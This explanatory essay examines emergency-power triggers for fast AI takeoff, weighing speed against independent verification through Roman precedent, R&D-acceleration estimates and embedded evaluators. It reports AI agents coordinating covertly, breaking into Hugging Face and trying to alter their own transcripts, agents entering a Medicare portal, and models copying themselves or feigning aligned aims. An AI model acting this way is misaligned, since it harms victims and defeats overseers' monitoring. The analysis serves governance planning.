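# Emergency triggers for fast AI takeoff: speed against verification

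## What an emergency trigger is and why fast AI progress strains it

An *emergency clause* is the part of a law or agreement that allows temporary extra powers when a stated danger arises. Most democratic constitutions have one, usually for war, insurrection or disaster. The *trigger* is the condition that must hold before anyone may use those powers. Researchers have recently proposed triggers for dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as well. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) urged the US government to draw up response plans for AI threats and decide beforehand which "red lines" would activate them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House report, asked governments to create democratically accountable powers for making decisions in a crisis, with trigger conditions defined in advance.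 An emergency clause for AI could stand alone or form part of an *AI settlement*, a lasting agreement within or between states on how they govern advanced AI.

In an invented case, a laboratory is training a model that it already uses as a research assistant. At the start of March, the model can finish programming jobs that take a skilled engineer a day. Three weeks later, it can finish jobs that take a month, and the laboratory's own tests suggest that it could find holes in the software that confines it. The laboratory reports this to a government official who has legal authority to halt the training run. Its managers add that the tests are rough, that they have safeguards, and that on Monday they will give the model most of the work on its successor. The government's testing institute could check all this, but it needs six weeks from the day it gets access. A rival company insists that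 the danger is real and the run must stop. The official can wait for the institute or act on the claims of two companies that both have money at stake.

The outline comes from a scenario by Wasil and colleagues. The company's older system speeds up AI research two- or threefold, and early estimates for the new one are tenfold. The company puts the new system to work because it fears that a less cautious competitor will get there first. Some employees worry about national security but do not know whom in government to contact. The model mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, but the evaluators doubt they could tell if it were lying. Wasil and colleagues offer this as a plausible story for planners, and forecasters disagree about how likely such a jump is. Here, *fast takeoff* means a rise in AI capabilities so quick that what once took years happens in months or weeks. Government intervention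 against a particular model is no longer hypothetical, because the US Commerce Department issued an order on Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026.

An emergency clause has four parts: the trigger, the decider, the powers and the end date. Any of them could cause the official trouble. If the trigger is "a model able to defeat its own confinement", it may be unclear whether rough tests by the laboratory count or only a finding by the institute. If the official is the decider, she needs to know whether she may act alone. Her powers may cover only the training run, or they may let her take charge of the laboratory. If she halts the run, somebody has to know when the halt lapses and what happens if the institute has not finished by then.

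A drafter can find such gaps without knowing when or whether the danger will come. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A drafter can imagine this happening today and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down.

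### The usual safeguard and its Roman model

Whoever gains power from an emergency has a reason to see one. The usual safeguard against invented emergencies is *independent verification*, in which a body other than the one that gains the powers confirms that the trigger is met. This is usually combined with a *fixed-term grant*, under which emergency power lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. The fixed term limits the damage if a real emergency has passed or if the verifiers wrongly confirmed one.

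The classic model for emergency powers is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. Two consuls, elected for a year, normally ran the state, and each could veto the other. In extreme danger, one of them could name a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice, who outranked both consuls until the danger was over. By the traditional account, he had to leave office within six months. Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The law of the exception*, treat this office as the pattern for the emergency powers in many modern constitutions. One body declares the emergency, another wields the powers, and the purpose is to restore the old order rather than create a new one. They contrast this with a legislative pattern, in which a parliament gives the executive temporary special powers through ordinary statutes. An AI emergency clause could take either form.

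The consul was an unusual verifier, because he belonged to the government and had no special means of investigating anything. His word was worth something because he gave up power by giving it, placing another man above himself. The nomination was a ritual that he carried out at night, so once he had made up his mind, the separation of roles delayed the Romans by only hours. He could decide quickly because he could hear about an approaching army and judge the threat for himself.

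The evidence for the six-month limit on Roman dictators is weaker than its reputation suggests. A 2022 review of Wilson's book *Dictator* in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review notes that the ancient historians Livy and Dionysius of Halicarnassus both mention the limit, but calls the term "supposed". In *Roman Dictatorship*, the legal historian Lukas van den Berge argues that no strict cap existed. He cites Marc de Wilde's count, in which six of the ninety-four recorded dictators seem to have stayed well past six months, and no surviving source treats the overstay as a scandal. On this view, the working rule was that a dictator should leave once he was no longer needed. The nineteenth-century scholar Theodor Mommsen, who wanted to present Roman public law as a closed system, turned this into an "absolute time limit". The other famous restriction, that dictators could not change the constitution,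 is also doubtful, since Nomi Claire Lazar found seven who passed laws that significantly altered the structure of government.

According to van den Berge, the restraints on dictators were mostly informal. The chief one was *fides publica*, the public good faith that Romans expected of a magistrate as a matter of religion and honour as well as law. He reports no recorded abuse of the office before the first century BC, but much of the record comes from Livy, who by van den Berge's own account wrote largely to supply examples of good and bad character. Eighty-eight dictators did not clearly exceed the six-month limit, which might mean that the rule was working or just that most of their tasks were short.

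Later events fit the informal explanation better. After 202 BC the office fell out of use for 120 years. When Sulla revived it in 82 BC, in the aftermath of civil war, it returned without the habits that had once made it safe, and he turned its powers on his personal enemies. Julius Caesar then had himself appointed four times, finally as dictator "for all time". This precedent is awkward for anyone writing an AI clause, because officials have no generations of custom to live up to in an AI emergency. The clause must therefore rely on its formal parts, which may have been the weaker safeguards in Rome.

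### When confirmation comes too late

An AI emergency lacks the advantage that made the Roman arrangement quick, because the evidence of danger is in a company's internal test results, which outsiders cannot see or easily reproduce. Developers have published their own danger thresholds, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that these differ substantially between companies and that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. They add that a dispute over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action altogether.

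The time between an event and an independent finding about it is the *verification delay*. Independent verification is fast enough only if this delay, plus the time it takes to carry out an order, is shorter than the time left before serious harm. In the invented case, the delay is six weeks and the laboratory hands over its research on Monday. By the time the institute reports, the laboratory may have already replaced the model that the finding concerns. The fixed six-month term could also cover several generations of models in a fast takeoff, so a grant that was reasonable for the first might still be in force when the facts behind it no longer hold.

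A drafter who concludes that outside confirmation will come too late has two main alternatives.

Under *provisional self-declaration*, the holder of the powers declares the emergency and acts at once, subject to later confirmation. The check is *after-the-fact review*, in which someone else must examine the declaration and the acts done under it once they have begun. In the invented case, the official halts the run on Friday, and a court or a parliamentary committee starts examining her reasons the following week. This keeps human judgment in the decision, which matters when the danger is unlike anything the drafters imagined. The typical error is a false declaration by an interested party. The official may want leverage over the laboratory, or her minister may want a crisis before an election. Even if she is honest, she may have relied on the rival that telephoned. The reviewers start work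 after her actions have changed the situation, and much of their evidence will come from her.

The other route is an *automatic response*, a measure that the parties agree on in advance and that takes effect when the trigger is met, without a new decision. For example, the run freezes when the laboratory's test score passes a set figure, whoever is in office. A similar arrangement is *pre-delegation*, in which a superior authorizes a subordinate or a machine in advance to act when set conditions hold. A duty officer with standing orders to halt any run that scores above the figure has pre-delegated authority, but she may still be able to hesitate, which nobody can do with a fully automatic response.

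AI companies have already written something similar, called "if-then commitments". The "if" is a dangerous capability and the "then" is a particular safety measure. The company decides in advance who will act and how, so nobody can invent an emergency when the time comes. But people still have to argue over what counts as danger, only earlier, when they choose the test and the threshold. The commitments are also voluntary.

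The likely error in an automatic response is a false alarm that nobody stops. For example, a fault in the scoring software could push a result over the threshold and freeze a run, as the rules require, when there is no good reason to freeze it. The freeze will continue if the drafters gave no one authority to override it. Even an official with that authority may not want to use it, because they would be blamed if restarting the run proved to be a mistake but could defend leaving it frozen by pointing to the rule.

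Both routes can end in permanent emergency rule. With self-declaration, the familiar risk is that the person who declared the emergency also controls most of the evidence about whether it is over, and keeps finding that it is not. Katz and McCubbins (2018), in *Constitutions of Exception*, argue that clauses for suspending a constitution threaten democratic stability for reasons that apply well beyond AI. An automatic response can become permanent even if no one is trying to hold on to power. Unlike an invasion, which eventually ends, a discovery about how to train a powerful model does not go away. If the trigger is "a model of this capability exists", the condition may stay met for good, and a measure that lasts as long as its trigger would then never lapse.

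Political pressure can make either outcome more likely. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that crises shorten decision times and weaken vetoes, which they see as an opportunity because it could allow international cooperation that is impossible in calm periods. The same effect is a hazard for an emergency clause, because an independent verifier in practice has a veto, as does a reviewer who can refuse to confirm a declaration.

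### Powers to stop and powers to control

How much this matters depends on what the clause allows. *Stopping powers* let someone halt AI work by freezing a training run, cutting off its computing power or withdrawing a model from use. *Controlling powers* give their holder command over people or institutions. According to International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide for constitution drafters, emergency provisions may permit a government to restrict rights, set aside institutional checks to concentrate decisions in the executive, and even delay elections. An AI clause could also let a government take over a laboratory and run its models for the government's own purposes.

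The case for speed is much stronger for powers to stop AI work than for powers to control it. The mildest stopping power is the *reversible hold*, a short stop that a later order can undo with little lasting loss, such as freezing a training run. If the official wrongly freezes the run for ten days, the laboratory loses that time, some money and perhaps ground to its rival, whereas the loss from wrongly waiting may be permanent. With controlling powers, acting too soon is the greater risk, because a mistaken grant gives its holder the means to resist correction. A minister who has taken over the country's most capable model can use it while the reviewers are still reading the file. So a drafter could reasonably accept self-declaration or an automatic response for a reversible hold and still insist on prior confirmation for anything that puts a person or an institution under new command.

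Limited early evidence suggests that the worst cases also call for stopping. Mengesha and colleagues rated a sample of government capabilities against scenarios from four classes of threat. Only one family of capabilities was needed for existential scenarios but not for merely catastrophic ones, and that was the containment of computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. The study was a pilot that covered 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice, and the team treats its specific rankings as tentative. The four classes include both loss of control over AI and concentration of power, and a clause that answers the first with broad controlling powers may worsen the second.

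The power to stop and the power to control can overlap. To stop a model that has copied itself onto rented machines, a government may need to enter the data centres of companies that did nothing wrong and order them to shut down equipment their customers depend on. The purpose is to stop the model, but doing so requires a good deal of control over third parties. A hold can also become a means of control over time. An official who freezes one laboratory and leaves its rival running favours the rival, at least for a while. If she can extend the freeze at will, she can demand something in return for lifting it, such as a seat on the board or first use of the model. She would then be using a power intended only for stopping to control the laboratory.

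## Working out how much time there is

To judge whether independent verification can happen in time, a drafter needs to estimate how fast a model's capabilities could grow and how long outsiders take to find out what happened inside a company. Both estimates are uncertain, and the growth estimates changed sharply during 2026.

### How AI could speed up AI research

The main reason to expect a jump within weeks is a feedback loop. AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and choose which ideas to try, and these tasks make up much of AI research and development (R&D). Better models do more of this work, so the next model arrives sooner and takes over more of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this loop could cause an "intelligence explosion", its term for a fast takeoff driven by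 AI itself. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate their own research.

Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning algorithms, training data and methods that run on existing machines. New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once, and can run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once a model matches an expert researcher at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

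The loop might still die out, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, framed the question around a single number in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). That number is *r*, the returns to research effort, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles.

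Suppose AI does all the research, so the workforce grows in step with the software. Each doubling of total research then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and progress stays steady. If *r* is 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and progress slows. If *r* is 1.2, each takes 0.87 times as long, and at 1.9 just over half as long, so progress keeps getting faster.

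Those last two values are the ends of the range that Chan and colleagues take from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data to make central estimates for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the model is stylized.

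Forethought's other paper from that year, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimated a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. These figures came from a simulation that drew its inputs at random from ranges Davidson and Houlden considered plausible. One input was how far software can improve before it hits a physical limit, which they estimated partly from guesses by people they interviewed. When commenters objected, the author who replied agreed that this range should be much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic outcomes. The 20% is therefore a weak basis for a legal deadline.

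Several other things could slow the loop down. Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If their experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, which is unsettled, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Text from the internet is running short, although models can learn mathematics and programming from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. The biggest training runs currently take three months or more, though a company can keep improving a finished model without starting again.

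The time each trip around the loop takes, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, may matter more than most models allow. Ord shows mathematically that growth cannot run away towards infinity at a definite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. This makes the most extreme outcome harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, but it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never runs away in this sense, and an official would find either kind hard to keep up with.

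On these estimates, the tenfold pace comes more than a year after full automation. A government would have some warning if it could see how much of the research AI was doing, but the companies hold most of that information.

### What the measurements show so far

According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's R&D with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI development. The letter was based partly on the claim that the companies were close to fully automating that development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found some empirical support for this claim, but much less evidence about how far automation would speed up AI capabilities.

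The closest outside look at that question is a review published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change, and attributed most of the change to AI.

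METR's estimate of the speed-up has important caveats, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports most fully. METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR guessed, with little confidence, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

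Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, and it would apply to almost any public finding about a fast takeoff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) mentions disagreements within METR's team.

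Other evidence suggests a slower takeoff. IFP noted that independent benchmarking by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. They also cite Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) as finding that productivity gains from automation have not reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

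Most of this is compatible with METR's report. Better AI assistants can speed up research even while the loop is too weak to sustain itself. METR described roughly that situation at Anthropic, where staff said that progress came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. Part of the disagreement with Epoch may come from the two sides having access to different models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic's Mythos being a single step up, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

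Anthropic had itself reported no sustained doubling of its pace, but its published estimates are close to METR's. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 documentation was 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased models. All three figures are below 2, though 2 is well inside METR's confidence interval. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded from her reading of the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

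If the trigger were "a sustained doubling of the pace of progress", the official could say that the pace had doubled and the company could say that it had not, both citing the same report. More data would narrow the interval, but collecting it takes months.

Forecasts have changed even more than the measurements. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group changed its forecasts only slightly. After METR's report came out, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" for 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. The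 term means a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

They worked out that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI itself. (A rough check gives the same answer, since four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. When they filtered the model to match that speed-up, the median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They warned that they had published the post quickly and that it might contain modelling errors.

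Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI takes over more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032, and raises the possibility that full automation would continue the present trend without accelerating it. These forecasters had much the same public evidence, but their forecasts differ by years.

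Another warning may have come since. *2027: When AI Starts Building Smarter AI* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says that OpenAI has rated a model called Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement. If this is true, OpenAI has crossed one of its own danger thresholds for this feedback loop, but a single blog post is weak evidence.

### How long outsiders took to find out

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a rare case with a known sequence of dates. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, to work on hacking tests. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but according to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of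 their own activity.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it published in August. On 26 August METR published an independent investigation it had conducted with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

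| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI attributes it to its own agents | 7 |
| 26 August | METR publishes its independent report | 44 |

The delay that matters depends on what the official wants to do. To freeze the agents, she needs to know whose they are, and that took seven days. The answer came from the company at fault, and she could reasonably have acted on it without waiting for confirmation, since a company has little reason to confess falsely to an attack. METR's report mattered for other questions, such as how the agents had coordinated and what they were trying to achieve. She would want those answers before deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume.

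It could easily have gone worse. If OpenAI had denied responsibility or failed to recognize its own agents, the official might have had no solid evidence until 26 August. If the agents had succeeded in altering their transcripts, even the independent investigators might have struggled.

In a second incident that summer, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September. That is 84 days, almost twice as long as METR's report on Hugging Face took, and it ended with a notification rather than an independent finding. A duty to report quickly, with a penalty for missing the deadline, would remedy this kind of delay. Hiring more investigators would not have shortened it, because outside investigators can't start on an incident nobody has told them about.

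Both incidents affected an outside organization that could notice something was wrong, but a jump in capabilities inside a laboratory might affect nobody outside it at first. METR's review of Anthropic is the better comparison for that case. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and appeared on 5 November, 85 days after it started. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and what it called unprecedented access to internal data. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. Anthropic therefore probably finished two more models while METR was studying how fast the company's models were improving.

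The delay was even longer if it is counted from the acceleration itself. METR compared progress before and after October 2025 and published the result 13 months later. Some of that wait was unavoidable, because a change in a trend can be detected only after enough new data points accumulate. A sudden jump would be easier to detect than a gradual change.

Future investigations could be faster than these. None of the investigators was working to an emergency deadline, and METR was trying to explain the causes of a trend, which is harder than checking whether a particular model can do a particular thing. Stationing evaluators permanently inside a company, which Anthropic has promised to accept, would also save the weeks spent getting access. But a drafter who assumes that outsiders will produce a finding within days is assuming they will work faster than they did in any of these cases.

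### How much a model can improve during the delay

Suppose that some capability doubles at regular intervals. Its growth while the official waits is then

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

with both times in the same unit. The usual figure for the doubling time comes from METR's measure of task length. METR records how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, then works out the length at which a model succeeds half the time. IFP's report has this length doubling roughly every seven months. In April 2026 Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months, and his colleague Eli Lifland put it at 4.5, because the newer models had continued a faster trend.

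If task length doubles every four months, the 44 days that METR spent on Hugging Face are 0.36 of a doubling, and task length grows about 1.3 times. If progress runs ten times as fast, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the doubling time falls to about 12 days, so the same 44 days contain 3.6 doublings and task length grows about 12 times. At that rate, a finding that would otherwise be slightly out of date describes a much weaker model than the one the company now has.

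| Delay in 2026 | Four-month doubling | Two-month doubling | 12-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days (OpenAI identifies its agents) | 1.04 times | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 44 days (METR reports on Hugging Face) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 12 times |
| 84 days (the government learns of the Medicare access) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | about 120 times |

The middle column shows what happens if the four-month figure halves. METR's finding about Anthropic does not establish that it has halved, because Anthropic's index and METR's task lengths are different measures, and the four-month estimate may already include some of the recent speed-up.

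A drafter can also use the formula to set a deadline for the verifiers. Once she decides how much growth she can tolerate before they report, the longest acceptable delay is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that growth factor. If she will accept a model that can handle tasks 1.5 times as long as the model that triggered the alarm could, the verifiers have about 71 days at a four-month doubling time and about 7 days at a 12-day doubling time. An investigation like METR's into Hugging Face would fit within 71 days, but 7 days is only as long as OpenAI needed to recognize its own agents.

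In the invented laboratory, a model goes from day-long jobs to month-long jobs in three weeks, a faster rate than any in the table. If a month has 20 working days, task length doubles about every five days, about 25 times as fast as the four-month rate. If that continued for the institute's full six weeks, task length would grow 400-fold. Nothing measured in 2026 comes close. This case is still worth planning for because the harm could be very large, but a clause designed only for it would mean losing outside confirmation in the many slower cases where there is time for it.

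The formula assumes smooth growth at a constant rate, which may not hold. It gives too low a number if AI is speeding up its own development, because the doubling time then shrinks during the delay, and too high a number if researchers run short of computing power. Capabilities can also increase in jumps. IFP describes Mythos as a significant jump in frontier models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and says that in the most worrying scenarios jumps of that size could come every week or even every day.

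### Why twice the task length is not twice the danger

The "12 times" in the table refers to task length, a measure of difficulty on tests, and not to danger. Test results can mislead. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025), language models had outscored people on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 and were still useless for most tasks. METR's newer measure, task length, has problems too, as the dispute over its result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had built their forecasts on it, but their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls it unclear what task length would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite length would. An official will find it even harder to judge danger from task length.

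Scoring models at a 50% success rate can also misstate how dangerous they are. A model that fails half the time is too unreliable for work such as accounting, but an attacker who can try a thousand times unnoticed may need only one success, so the model could be dangerous on tasks much longer than its score. Some harmful plans fail at the first mistake, and for those the score overstates the danger.

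Danger also depends on what defenders can do in the same period. Chan and colleagues expect that in cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. The same doubling could therefore change little in cybersecurity but a great deal in biology.

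Many dangers have something like a threshold. Suppose escaping from a laboratory's computers would take a skilled person 40 hours. A model that doubles its task length from one hour to two still can't escape, but a later doubling from 20 hours to 40 could make escape a realistic possibility.

So the official should ask how many doublings separate the model from a specific dangerous ability. If the model can now manage 10-hour tasks and escaping is a 40-hour task, two doublings remain. If the length of task it can manage doubles every four months, she has about eight months, which is ample time for a 44-day investigation. If it doubles every 12 days, she has 24 days, and the investigators would report 20 days after the model became able to escape. The 40-hour figure is the least certain number in this calculation, because somebody has to estimate it before any model has escaped that way.

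## Verifying quickly and acting on incomplete evidence

If an official has 24 days but investigators need 44, she can either get answers sooner or act before all of them are in. Both are easier if she splits the investigation into three questions: whether an incident occurred, what the model can do, and why it acted as it did.

Investigators can often settle the first within days, because an incident leaves logs and usually a victim. Settling the second takes testing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and the assessment window lasted one month. METR was studying the broad risk that the companies' own AI agents would act against their developers' wishes, so checking one model for one ability could be quicker.

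Finding out why a model acted as it did usually takes longest. METR proposes examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Early answers can also be wrong. After Claude models got into outside organizations' systems during security tests, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the company later walked that letter back.

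As in the Hugging Face case, the official can freeze a run once she knows whose model is responsible, and leave the question of why until she decides whether work may resume. How far the hold should reach depends on what the model can do. If a clause requires all three answers before anyone may act, it delays the most urgent decision, the freeze, until the question that takes longest is answered. In the invented case no incident has happened, so she has to start with what the model can do, and saving time on that question matters most.

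### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Investigators who arrive after the event start slowly. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. AI can speed up verification, but in this case it also reduced accuracy.

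In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed putting the investigators in place beforehand. Every leading AI company would host a team of *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes station supervisors inside a bank. The case for doing this in AI is strong because outsiders can see so little. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

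Anthropic committed to the plan at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

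OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They get some valuable material, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. But the projects are short and have set topics. Apollo's team of six stays for four months and Transluce has six weeks, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects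 to deepen these relationships.

This difference matters for an emergency clause because a permanent team can start on the day of the alarm, while a team whose project has ended must first negotiate access again, unless the agreement says otherwise.

A laboratory can also give its evaluators more time by delaying the next step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for legal speed limits to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), reposted by Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to the idea, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on later models, except for safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. In the invented case, a 14-day wait would postpone the Monday handover but still leave the institute four weeks short.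 Ninety days would be more than enough, and would just cover the 85 days that METR's review of Anthropic took.

### Captured, misled or shut out

Evaluators who depend on a laboratory for money may go easy on it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie worry that many AI assessors are small and that some of their staff may own shares in the companies they assess. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, which is owned by Accenture. Tom's Guide notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business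 with the laboratory.

METR's record is more encouraging because it shows that public criticism doesn't always end an evaluator's relationship with a developer. In May 2026, METR reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it had given any other evaluator. But METR is a non-profit with a reputation to protect, and a contractor hoping for more work might write a gentler report.

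Honest evaluators can still be fooled, either by the company or by the model. OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If other employees approach Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. As for the model, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants evaluators who can recognize a failed test, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own transcripts in July, so an official should want at least some evidence from records that the model couldn't alter.

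A company can also limit what evaluators learn. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, which could cover nearly anything important. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them said publicly that they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

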